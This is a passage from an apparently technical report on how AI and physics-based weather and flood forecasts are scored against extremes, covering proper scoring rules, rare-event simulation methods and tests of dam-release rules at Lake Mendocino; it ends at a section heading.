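Choosing gauges with complete records can make this worse. Taccari and colleagues tested AIFL on rivers with continuous measurements from 2021 to 2024, which would exclude any gauge lost in a flood during those years. They attribute the sharp fall in available gauges after 2015 to data providers not updating their records, so flood damage may explain very little of it. Evaluators could check which gauges stopped reporting during large storms, then estimate those floods from high-water marks.

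Some floods occur where there are no gauges. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes a model that Google trained using news data to forecast flash floods in cities. If evaluators also used news reports to score such a model, they could count a correct warning as a false alarm because no reporter covered the flood.

### From a correct forecast to a correct decision

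Stephenson distinguishes a forecast's skill from its value, which depends on what the user can do with the forecast. Suppose a farmer can move livestock for $10,000 and would otherwise lose $100,000 in a flood. Moving them saves money on average if more than 10% of warnings come true, so the 17% precision of Google's first model for 100-year floods would be enough. A factory that would lose $100,000 in a flood but must spend $50,000 on each shutdown would do better to ignore the same warnings.

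People may also fail to act on a good forecast. Forecasters generally predicted the Palm Sunday tornadoes of 1965 well, but 266 people died, according to *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, a history by the US National Weather Service. Investigators found that the public did not understand the danger or know that tornadoes could be forecast. The changes that followed included replacing the term "tornado forecast" with "tornado watch".

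None of the river tests covers the last step, using the forecast to issue warnings and make decisions. Wenzhong Li, a reviewer of Google's version 2 paper, noted that the company's warning system also has to check incoming data, map the flooded area and distribute alerts, while the paper evaluates only the predicted flow. A dam operator who receives an accurate forecast can still release too much water, and the forecast would score well against the flows measured upstream.

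## How scoring changes the verdict on record-breaking weather

In 2026 two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether learned models can forecast record-breaking weather. They defined records in nearly the same way, and both compared learned models with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. They disagreed mainly because they evaluated different kinds of forecast with different scores.

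### A win for the physics-based model

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution forecast (HRES), a single run of its physics-based model. For each land grid point outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Anything more extreme in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave could produce many records.

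Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models had smaller wind errors. On record-breaking events alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times. The 2018 results were similar.

The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, while HRES had much less of this bias. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a "structural extrapolation problem", with something like a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Co-author Sebastian Engelke said in a press release from KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme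 events.

### Why a forecast of the average is too mild

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison confused the type of forecast with its quality. Developers usually train models such as GraphCast to minimise squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. If 36 and 42 degrees are equally likely, that forecast is 39, even if 39 is very unlikely. A single physics-based run predicts one possible outcome, so it can predict 42.

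To see how large the effect can be, suppose temperatures on a given date follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. A physics-based run has the same spread and a correlation of 0.9 with the actual temperature. A second forecaster multiplies each run's departure from the date's average by 0.9, which minimizes the average squared error.

| | Single run | Scaled-down copy |
|---|---|---|
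| Root-mean-square error, all days | 2.24 | 2.18 |
| Root-mean-square error, days 15 degrees above normal | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Average forecast on those days, degrees above normal | 13.5 | 12.2 |
| Forecasts of more than 15 above normal, compared with the number that occur | the same number | about a third |

The copy contains the same information as the run. It does slightly better on average, but it predicts too few extremes and makes them too mild. Its shortfall grows linearly, from about 2.9 degrees on a day 15 degrees above normal to 3.8 on a day 20 degrees above. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the learned models, so this alone is not evidence of a cap. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Beyond the record* and note that even a perfect forecast of the average would underestimate the outcomes that turned out to be extreme.

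Averaging physics-based forecasts also makes them milder. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES predicted a higher temperature than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for more than 80% of the 2022 heat records. HRES's error on those records was much smaller than the ensemble average's.

Averaging probably doesn't explain everything Zhang and colleagues found, however. In the example, the extra error from scaling down gets larger as forecasts become less accurate, so HRES's advantage should have grown with lead time, but it shrank. Something else probably helped HRES at short lead times, possibly the choice of data used as the truth.

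### The forecaster's dilemma

Zhang and colleagues' main measure also used only the cases in which a record occurred. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) warn in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if evaluators look only at catastrophes, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

The Brier score illustrates this. It is the average, over all days, of the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose extreme heat occurs on 10 days out of 1,000.

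| Forecast | Brier score, 10 extreme days | Brier score, all 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on 20 days, including all 10 extreme ones, and 0% on the rest | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 100% every day | 0 | 0.990 |
| 0% every day | 1 | 0.010 |

The forecaster who always predicts extreme heat gets a perfect score when only the extreme days are counted, but by far the worst score when all days are counted.

A forecaster who never predicts extreme heat also scores close to zero, for the same reason that percent correct was misleading for Finley's tornadoes. Evaluators therefore usually report how much a forecast improves on a reference forecast. Here the first forecaster scores 50% better than someone who always says 0%.

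Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran further checks. One compared the models on precision and recall, which take false alarms into account, and HRES did better than each learned model. They varied the balance between misses and false alarms by raising or lowering all of a model's forecasts by the same multiple of their standard deviation. This should offset much of the mildness that averaging causes, so averaging explains this result less well than it explains the errors on records. But the main comparison checked the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which its forecasts start, so the two kinds of model had different lists of records to predict.

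### Scores that count every case

Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they believe. The Brier score is proper. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. If evaluators drop the days without the event, only (1 − p)² remains, and the best choice is always to say 100%.

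The Brier score concerns a single threshold, such as the old record, and ignores how far the temperature goes past it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz.

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the observed temperature y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The score is in degrees, and for a single-value forecast it equals the absolute error. For an ensemble, it equals the average distance between the members and the observed temperature, minus half the average distance between two members drawn at random.

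To focus on extremes, evaluators use the threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up forecast errors only at thresholds above a chosen level. They get the same result by raising every forecast value and observation below that level to the level itself and then computing the ordinary CRPS.

Suppose 36 and 42 degrees are equally likely and extreme heat begins at 40. One forecaster issues an ensemble with one member at each temperature, and another issues the average, 39.

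| Outcome | CRPS, ensemble | CRPS, average | Threshold-weighted CRPS, ensemble | Threshold-weighted CRPS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 degrees | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 42 degrees | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Mean of the two | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

The forecast of 39 has a perfect threshold-weighted score on the cooler day because it gives no chance of extreme heat. The ensemble receives a small penalty on both days but has a better overall score.

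A good score still doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are right. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel and colleagues, 2025) points out that forecasts can pass the ordinary calibration checks and still fail in the tail. It applies a check for extremes alone, from *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024), in two parts. The number of times the temperature passes a high threshold should match the sum of the forecast probabilities, and the amounts by which it passes should match the forecast distribution above the threshold. For example, half of the record temperatures should be higher than the forecast median for record temperatures.

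### Heat records in 2022

Wessel and colleagues evaluated ensembles rather than single forecasts. They tested Google's WeatherNext 2, which has 64 members and is trained directly on the CRPS, and WeatherGen, a 56-member operational version of the learned model GenCast. They compared both with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. They scored temperature forecasts over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, using ECMWF's analysis as the truth. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5 for that place, month and hour.

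They also corrected the ECMWF ensemble with a method that many weather services use in some form. For each place and lead time, they replaced the ensemble with a normal curve, calculating its centre from the ensemble's average and the time of year, and its width from the ensemble's spread. They derived the formulas from forecasts made in 2018 and 2019.

| | ECMWF ensemble | Corrected ECMWF ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
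|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in CRPS, all temperatures, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in Brier score, records, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Observed records divided by number forecast, 3 days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.97 |
| Records above every member, all lead times | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The simple correction closed a little over half of the gap between the ECMWF ensemble and WeatherNext 2 on the Brier score, and all of it on the share of missed records, meaning those above every ensemble member. The Brier score is the better guide, because the share of missed records depends only on cases in which a record occurred, so a forecaster can reduce it just by widening the ensemble. The corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred, which helped it catch more of them. The same objection applies to the contrast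 between 39–45% and 9–17%, although WeatherNext 2 did not get its low figure by predicting too many records.

A correction can even make record forecasts worse. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, also fitted normal curves to 2022 forecasts, but updated them daily using the previous 60 days of forecasts. They used a coarser grid, daily maximum temperatures, and ERA5 as the truth. The correction improved the ECMWF ensemble's overall CRPS from 1.02 to 0.82 degrees. But the ensemble went from predicting about 1.1 times as many records as occurred to predicting 2.8 times as many, and its Brier score for records got about 6% worse.

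The same correction improved WeatherNext 2's overall score by 29% and raised the number of records it predicted from 0.37 to 1.97 times the number that occurred. Wang and colleagues then adjusted only the probability of a record, based on how often records had followed similar forecasts in the previous 60 days. This brought the ratio to 0.97 and improved the Brier score by a further 11%. An agency that cares about one threshold can therefore do well with a simple correction for that threshold, but it can't assume a correction for ordinary temperatures will help.

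### The choice of truth

WeatherNext 2 predicted about the right number of records in one of these studies and little more than a third of the records in the other. The two teams used different grids and different daily temperatures, and they also disagreed about which records had been set. Wessel and colleagues counted 795,818 record cases in ECMWF's analysis for 2022 and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

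Scoring against ERA5 instead removed much of the learned models' advantage. At three days, the lead time of the 24% result, the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records, but at three and a half days the learned models were ahead again. Most of their losses came from records that appeared only in ECMWF's analysis. Developers had fine-tuned both models on that analysis, which shows more detail over mountains than ERA5 does, and the models had learned to predict that detail. In 2020, an older version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 did the opposite, beating the ECMWF ensemble when scored against ERA5 but doing worst of all the models when scored against the analysis.

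The choice of truth may also explain part of Zhang and colleagues' result. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid for 2020, using the same truth for every model. With ERA5 as the truth, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records two days ahead, but with ECMWF's analysis as the truth, HRES had the smallest errors. This fits another check by Zhang and colleagues, in which HRES also beat versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather when they used the analysis for all three. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset, so that part of the original finding is more secure.

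Temperature readings from weather stations can help test whether the learned models' advantage is real. Neither WeatherNext 2 nor WeatherGen trained directly on these readings, although ECMWF used them in producing both datasets. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the ECMWF ensemble's three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. About half of the station records exceeded every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's. The learned models' advantage therefore seems real but smaller than in the main results, and all the ensembles missed many more records at stations than on the grid.

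### Beyond one year of heat

Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature and only one year, 2022. Temperature is easier to test than rain or wind because it varies smoothly and provides many cases. Their reference period also ended in 2017, while WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021. Some of the 2022 records may therefore have been lower than temperatures in the model's training data for the same place. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with GraphCast, because the version they tested on 2020 was trained on data up to 2019.

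Van Velthoven and colleagues defined records using the longer period 1979–2021, which removes this problem. They compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble over land in 2022, using ERA5 as the truth. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% better for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. Three of the four were also 16–19% better for wind, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. At ten days ahead, the advantage for heat shrank to 2–10%.

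They then calculated how much of each improvement came from days with a record and how much from days without one. For WeatherNext 2's heat forecasts, about 99% came from days without a record. The model gave less probability to records that didn't happen, but it was hardly any better at forecasting those that did. Avoiding false alarms is a real improvement, but a town that mainly wants fewer missed heatwaves would gain little. For the most extreme cold records, by contrast, all four learned ensembles did better on the records themselves.

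In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau and colleagues forecast 178 tropical cyclones that had reached hurricane strength, 53 of them in 2025. For each storm, they turned the ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. WeatherNext 2 did better than the ECMWF ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, and operational GenCast did better on 78%. But both learned models underestimated peak winds, while the ECMWF ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. An ensemble can therefore underestimate intensity too, even if it was not trained to predict the average.

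The cyclone test also includes only storms that formed. The position score uses only the ensemble members that contain the storm, and the researchers left out storms that too few members had produced. The test therefore wouldn't penalize a model that often predicted cyclones that never formed. The researchers acknowledge that checking the predicted chance of a cyclone would require including periods without one. They also cite the TCBench benchmark, in which an American physics-based ensemble tracked storms better than the learned ensembles tested.

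The August 2022 floods in Pakistan are more relevant to a flood agency. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tested forecasts of the rain there and of a heatwave in China that month. They ran three single-forecast models, FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO, 50 times each from slightly altered starting conditions to create ensembles, then compared these with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and its learned ensemble, AIFS ENS.

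Each ensemble was scored on how well it distinguished days above the local 99th percentile from other days, with 1 being perfect and 0 no better than chance. One day ahead, the best GraphCast ensemble scored about 0.86 for rain in Pakistan and 0.94 for heat in China. FuXi's score for rain fell from 0.83 to 0.32 as the lead time increased, and SFNO never reached 0.44. AIFS ENS did significantly better than the physics-based ensemble up to five days ahead for rain and six for heat. The choice of model affected the scores far more than the method of altering the starting conditions.

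This test counts ordinary days as well as extreme ones, but it provides little evidence about record-breaking weather. Daily rain above the 99th percentile is far more common than the four-standard-deviation rains that flooded a third of Pakistan. The score also depends only on how a forecaster ranks the days, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. The test used ERA5 as the truth, but Almeida and colleagues warn that ERA5 is unreliable for rain in the tropics and in places with few observations, and both conditions apply to this flood. They chose the two regions and the month because disasters had occurred, so the case studies can't show how often the models would have raised false alarms in a normal August.

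### What a fair comparison needs

Evaluators should fix the threshold before they look at the test data. Zhang and colleagues point out that many earlier studies took it from the test data. Both sides of the heat dispute avoided this by using old records. But a local record is a weak test of extrapolation, as Dubai's storm showed. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, and the withheld-hurricane experiment is still better evidence on that question.

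The forecasts also have to be of the same type. If only single forecasts are available, evaluators can convert them all to probabilities in the same way. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, did this for GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES in 2020. They assumed only that a higher forecast should mean a higher chance of extreme heat, and estimated the probabilities from the data. This method would give the single run and its scaled-down copy in the earlier example identical scores. After the conversion, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable, including wind, at every lead time. However, Biegert and colleagues fitted the probabilities to the same year they tested, so the scores show what each model could achieve with ideal correction, and a working system would do somewhat worse.

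Biegert and colleagues also describe a parallel study in which three scoring methods ranked the same forecasts differently. All the models started from the same analysis, which also served as the truth. HRES did best when the researchers scored only observed records. With the converted probabilities, it led at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. On a squared-error score that included all cases and gave more weight to extremes, HRES was the worst at long lead times. The learned models lost points mostly for misses, and HRES mostly for false alarms.

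Counting every case is necessary to avoid rewarding exaggeration, but the total score should be reported alongside separate scores for record and ordinary days, as Van Velthoven and colleagues do. An agency can then give more weight to the kind of error that has worse consequences for it. The agency should also see the result for each dataset used as truth, preferably including weather station measurements.

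By these standards, learned ensembles forecast the local heat records of 2022 at least as well as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of that year, and probably better, which supports Wessel and colleagues on heat. Zhang and colleagues were right that the learned single forecasts were too mild to use directly as warnings of records. They also claimed that probabilistic models trained on the same data would probably have similar trouble, but this has not held up for local heat records.

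Better scoring can't make up for a lack of events, however. Van Velthoven and colleagues also looked at temperatures that beat the old record by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum. For forecasts two days ahead, the learned ensembles had a threshold-weighted CRPS 55–62% better than that of the ECMWF ensemble, partly because the ECMWF ensemble predicted about eight times as many of these events as occurred. But there were only 28 cases in 2022, counting each grid point and time separately, and some probably came from the same heatwave.

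## Simulating events nobody has observed

An engineer can use a simulator to test a dam-release rule on a storm larger than any on record, and repeat the test as often as computing time allows. Measuring how often very rare failures occur can still take an enormous number of runs. The results apply to real floods only if the simulated weather, river and forecasts behave like the real ones.

### The cost of plain simulation

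The simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, is to draw random conditions at their natural frequencies, run the system under each and count the failures. If the failure probability is p, n runs produce about np failures, and the relative standard error of the estimate (its standard error divided by p) is about 1/√(np). A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. For a one-in-a-million failure, this takes about 100 million runs, or more than three years of computing at one second per run.

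A simulation produces a 200-year flood at a given site about once every 200 simulated years. If a warning system misses 10% of these floods, an evaluator would need about 900 of them, or about 180,000 simulated years, to estimate the miss rate with a standard error of one percentage point. Detailed climate models are far too slow to simulate that many years.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Let f(x) be the natural probability density of the conditions x. The evaluator draws n cases from another density, g(x), that makes dangerous conditions more common, and gives each failure a weight of f(x)/g(x):

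estimated p = (1/n) × Σ [f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)] × 1(run i fails).

The term 1(run i fails) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If g makes some condition 1,000 times as common as it really is, a failure under that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as g gives every kind of failure some chance of occurring.

Suppose a dam overflows whenever a storm's rainfall is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, and rainfall follows a normal curve. Each storm then has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing an overflow. If the evaluator moves the centre of the curve up to 4.75, half of the simulated storms cause an overflow. About 540 of these runs can then estimate the original chance of an overflow as precisely as 100 million runs using the original curve.

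A poor choice of g can produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. Suppose a jammed gate also causes an overflow once in a million storms, whatever the rainfall. If the evaluator changes only the rainfall, the 540 runs will almost certainly include no jammed gates. The estimate will be about half the true risk, but its apparent standard error will still be about 10%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues applied the idea to driverless cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). They trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, then weighted the results to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic. This avoided the hundreds of millions of test miles that Kalra and Paddock had calculated would be needed. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*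 (2024) builds on the same training technique.

### Splitting

Splitting also estimates a probability, but it reaches the failure in steps. The evaluator chooses a series of levels between normal operation and failure, such as increasing water heights behind a dam. When a run reaches the next level, the evaluator restarts several copies from that point with different random disturbances, and drops the runs that never reached it. If there are six steps and one run in ten completes each, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, 5,400 short runs per step, or 32,400 in total, give a standard error of 10% of the estimate. Eshra and colleagues used a similar form of splitting on language models.

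The evaluator needs a score that shows which runs are heading for the rare event. In *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather*, researchers started 400 runs of a simplified physics-based climate model in early July and looked for week-long heatwaves beginning on 1 August. At intervals, they duplicated some runs and stopped others based on their scores. When they used the standard score, the current temperature, the method failed at return periods beyond about 100 years and wrongly suggested that heatwaves had an upper limit. They then used a learned emulator's forecast of each run's temperature for the target week as the score.

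Steered by the forecasts, 400 runs gave accurate return periods up to 50,000 years, the length of the plain simulation that the researchers used as a check. Without steering, 400 runs were accurate only up to about 50 years. For 10,000-year events, extreme value curves fitted to 400 years of data had uncertainty ranges up to four times as wide as those from the steered runs. In the US Midwest, steering was more than 100 times as efficient as plain simulation for events that rare. Over France, it improved precision by a factor of at most 25.

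The emulator alone gave wrong estimates of how often heatwaves occur, even for fairly common ones. These errors did not bias the steered results, because the emulator only helped to choose which runs to copy, and the climate model still computed the weather. A worse emulator would have wasted more runs. But the return periods describe heatwaves in the climate model, and the researchers did not test how closely these match real ones.

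### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing finds examples of failure but doesn't estimate how often failures occur. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold level when another aircraft comes too close. A learning algorithm controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. It was rewarded for near mid-air collisions, defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and penalised for wide misses and unlikely manoeuvres. It therefore tended to find the most likely route to a near-collision.

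The algorithm found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Plain simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In some of the three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and ACAS X told all three pilots to keep the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

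The 18% is not a failure rate, because Lee and colleagues started with encounters that were likely to end in a near-collision and the algorithm then steered the pilots towards one. The other 82 encounters were not necessarily safe, since the algorithm may have missed a route to failure. The failure rate came from separate plain simulations of 75 million encounters, in which the chance of a near-collision was 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS, the older system. Plain simulation was practical because near-collisions were common enough in these encounters for about 27,000 to occur.

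Lee and colleagues also searched for cases in which only one of the two systems failed. From 2,700 starting points, they found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. Before a software update, a flood agency could search in the same way for storms that the old version catches and the new one misses.

Researchers can also search for dangerous weather. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north to Canada in 2022. They looked for small changes to the starting atmospheric conditions that would have sent it two days later into the US East Coast, where Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012. They used a partly learned weather model that let them calculate how each change would affect the pressure at the target location. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the altered storm reached a pressure of 919 hPa, compared with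 940 hPa for Sandy. They found similar storms by altering four other hurricanes.

None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced anything close to the altered Fiona. Hakim and Agrawal take this as a sign that the storm is unlikely, but their method does not give its probability. The storm's strength depends on how heavily they penalized large changes. With ten times the penalty, the pressure fell only to 950 hPa, and with no penalty it fell to 896 hPa. The model's grid is also too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core. Its unaltered forecast put Fiona's pressure at 976 hPa, when the real pressure was about 930 to 935 hPa. An emergency planner could use the altered storm to test an evacuation plan, but an insurer could not set a price from it alone.

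### Thousands of years of artificial weather

Researchers can also generate a very long artificial record and count the extremes in it. This is plain simulation again, but learned models do it with much less computation. Paciorek and Cooley generated their 10,560 years with ACE2, an emulator trained on ERA5, in 12 runs of 880 years. Each run took about 36 hours on one graphics processor. Engineers need estimates of extremely rare rainfall to design dams and nuclear plants, and in 2024 the US National Academies recommended basing those estimates on very large sets of climate simulations.

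With this much data, the standard error was generally below 15% for rainfall and below 5% for temperature, even for 100,000-year events. But these figures don't include any error in the emulator, which is difficult or impossible to check for the most extreme events. The runs also repeated the ocean temperatures and other outside conditions of 2001–2022 about 480 times, so they can't show what weather would follow from conditions that did not occur in those years.

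Ashcroft, Poulston and colleagues (2026) simulated river flow on the Elbe in *Evaluation of AI-based seasonal weather ensembles as input for fluvial flood risk*. They generated 1,008 winters by running 14 separately trained copies of a learned weather model from eight start dates, with nine versions of each starting state. They then ran each winter through a river model with 43 different starting conditions, which gave 43,344 seasons of flow. Insurers use such collections, called event sets, to estimate losses from floods that have not happened.

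The simulated winters matched the region's usual rainfall well, except that they were slightly too dry in the wettest areas. The simulations also produced a much wider variety of extreme storms than a statistical method that insurers commonly use. Ashcroft and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

The 43,344 seasons provide much less information than 43,344 independent ones would, because they contain only 1,008 winters of weather, all started from the same eight days in November 2023. The comparison with past rainfall could also miss errors in the learned rainfall model, because Ashcroft and colleagues used that model to calculate both the historical and the simulated rainfall so that both records were treated alike. They calibrated the river model to measured flows, which would help correct an average error in the rainfall but not necessarily an error in the largest storms.

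Chang and Sapsis, engineers at MIT, generate maps of extreme storms without a long artificial record. Their model learned the spatial patterns of storms from six months of US rainfall maps, and they estimated the frequency of heavy rain from 25 years of data (Chu, 2026, *Generating scenarios for extreme events, without extreme data*). The model can produce thousands of possible maps of a 100-year storm, but the "100-year" label is only as reliable as the frequency estimate.

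### A release rule in a 200-year flood

Water agencies in California have run dam-release rules through simulated 200-year floods, adding a decision step that these weather and flood studies leave out. Lake Mendocino, on a branch of the Russian River, stores water for dry periods and holds back floods. Its 1986 operating manual sets a seasonal storage limit that does not depend on weather forecasts. Under forecast-informed reservoir operations, the operators would keep more water when no storm is forecast and release it early when one is.

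The local agency Sonoma Water developed a rule based on an ensemble of 61 inflow forecasts for the next 15 days. The software calculates the share of forecasts in which storage would exceed 111,000 acre-feet (about 137 million cubic metres). If that share is higher than a set limit, which depends on the lead time, the operators release water. A hybrid version keeps winter storage lower, capping it at 80,050 acre-feet unless a flood is passing through. Another rule uses a single forecast for the next five days.

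The developers had past forecasts only for 1985–2010. The only major flood in that period, in February 1986, was about a 25-year event, according to *Section 2.7 Reservoir Management Tools* by CW3E, a research centre at the University of California, San Diego. Hydrologists therefore simulated larger floods by multiplying the heaviest five days of rain from the storms of 1986, 1997 and 2006 until the average three-day inflow matched the estimated 200-year and 500-year values. They scaled up the rainfall forecasts as well. In every simulated flood, the ensemble and hybrid rules spilled less water over the emergency spillway than the existing rules did. The 2006 storm scaled badly because its rain had fallen in such a short time that multiplying it gave extremely high one-day totals.

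A longer storm gave a different result. The engineering firm HDR's *Water Control Plan (WCP) Alternative Analysis* (2020) covers an 18-day pattern from 2006, scaled so that total inflow over the 18 days matched the 200-year and 500-year volumes. The table compares the results with earlier estimates from the main assessment, which used the 1985–2017 record and scaled floods from 1986, 1995, 1997 and 2006 (CW3E, *Lake Mendocino Full Viability Assessment*, 2020). Each figure is the change in the largest uncontrolled spill relative to the existing rules.

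| Release rule | 200-year, earlier estimate | 200-year, 18-day storm | 500-year, earlier estimate | 500-year, 18-day storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble forecasts | −60% | +22% | −28% | −7% |
| Hybrid | −78% | −68% | −55% | −44% |
| Five-day forecast | −59% | +3% | −30% | 0% |

In the 200-year version of the long storm, the ensemble rule spilled 22% more than the existing rules, although the earlier estimate was 60% less. In the 500-year version it spilled slightly less than the existing rules, so a result for one flood may not hold for a larger one, even of the same shape. The hybrid kept most of its advantage, possibly because it leaves more empty space in winter and so depends less on the forecasts.

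The effects on downstream towns were small because the lake collects water from only about 105 of the Russian River basin's 1,485 square miles. In the 200-year run, the ensemble rule raised the peak flow at Hopland by 2% and the hybrid lowered it by 3%.

A single "200-year flood" is therefore not enough to test a release rule. Hydrologists can match the 200-year inflow over three days or 18 days, and start from a short storm or a long one. These choices produce different floods, and at Lake Mendocino they determined whether the ensemble rule looked better or worse than the existing ones.

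### How good the forecasts would be

Scaling the forecasts along with the rain assumes that the percentage error would be the same for a 200-year storm as for the smaller one. Suppose forecasters predicted 80 mm before a storm that brought 100 mm. Doubling both figures gives a forecast of 160 mm for a 200 mm storm. But some learned models' predictions levelled off when researchers withheld extremes from training. If real forecasts for the larger storm levelled off too, at 120 mm for example, the release rule would let out too little water beforehand.

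This test is easier still because of how the developers tuned the ensemble rule. They tried 1,773 sets of limits on the 1985–2010 record and gave a score of zero to any set that led to a spill. The highest-scoring limits may therefore suit the particular forecasts issued before the 1986 flood, and the scaled 1986 floods reuse those forecasts. CW3E's *Yuba-Feather Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment Appendices* (2025), which concerns two other Californian rivers, also includes scaled versions of the 1986 flood.

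Synthetic forecasts reduce the dependence on one set of past forecasts. They are artificial forecasts with errors like those of real ones, and evaluators can generate many for the same flood. In the method of Brodeur, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Ensemble Forecasts*, a program looks for the 30 past periods whose river flows were most similar to those in the new flood and picks one of them at random. It then takes the ensemble forecast from that time and scales it for each day ahead:

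synthetic forecast = past forecast × (flow in the new flood ÷ flow in the past period).

This method also keeps the ratio of forecast to flow the same in larger floods. In past forecasts for five Californian reservoirs, Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that the ratio changes with flood size. But those forecasts covered 1990–2019, and a 30-year record has only about a 14% chance of including a 200-year flood at any one site.

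Brodeur and colleagues limited the scaling because it uses the actual flow in the new flood. This can give a ten-day forecast information that no forecaster would have had, making forecasts too skilful at long lead times. They also tested whether the synthetic forecasts were realistic enough to use in judging a release rule. They ran a simulated reservoir once with the real forecasts and many times with synthetic ones, then checked whether the water levels from the real forecasts looked like a random draw from the levels in the synthetic runs. The new method did consistently better than an older one, which had done reasonably well on ordinary forecast scores but had weaknesses that appeared only in a reservoir simulation.

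Researchers have since used synthetic forecasts to compare release policies at Lake Oroville, also in California, on floods scaled to 100-, 200- and 300-year sizes. According to CW3E's *Publication Notice* (2026), one policy, which recalculates the best releases every day, did well on the scaled floods when it used the original forecasts. But across 100 sets of synthetic forecasts, its results varied much more than those of the other policies, which an evaluator with only the original forecasts would not have seen.

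The Lake Mendocino FIRO Steering Committee concluded in its *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (2021) that forecast-informed operations were viable there, and it supported adopting them. The US Army Corps of Engineers has since drafted a new manual that would let operators store extra water based on five-day forecasts, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)*, a page from RRFC, a local water district. The five-day rule that HDR tested had no advantage over the existing rules in the long 2006 storm. The Corps' version may differ in detail, but it should be tested on the same storm with many synthetic forecasts before operators rely on it in a large flood.

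### When the simulation is wrong

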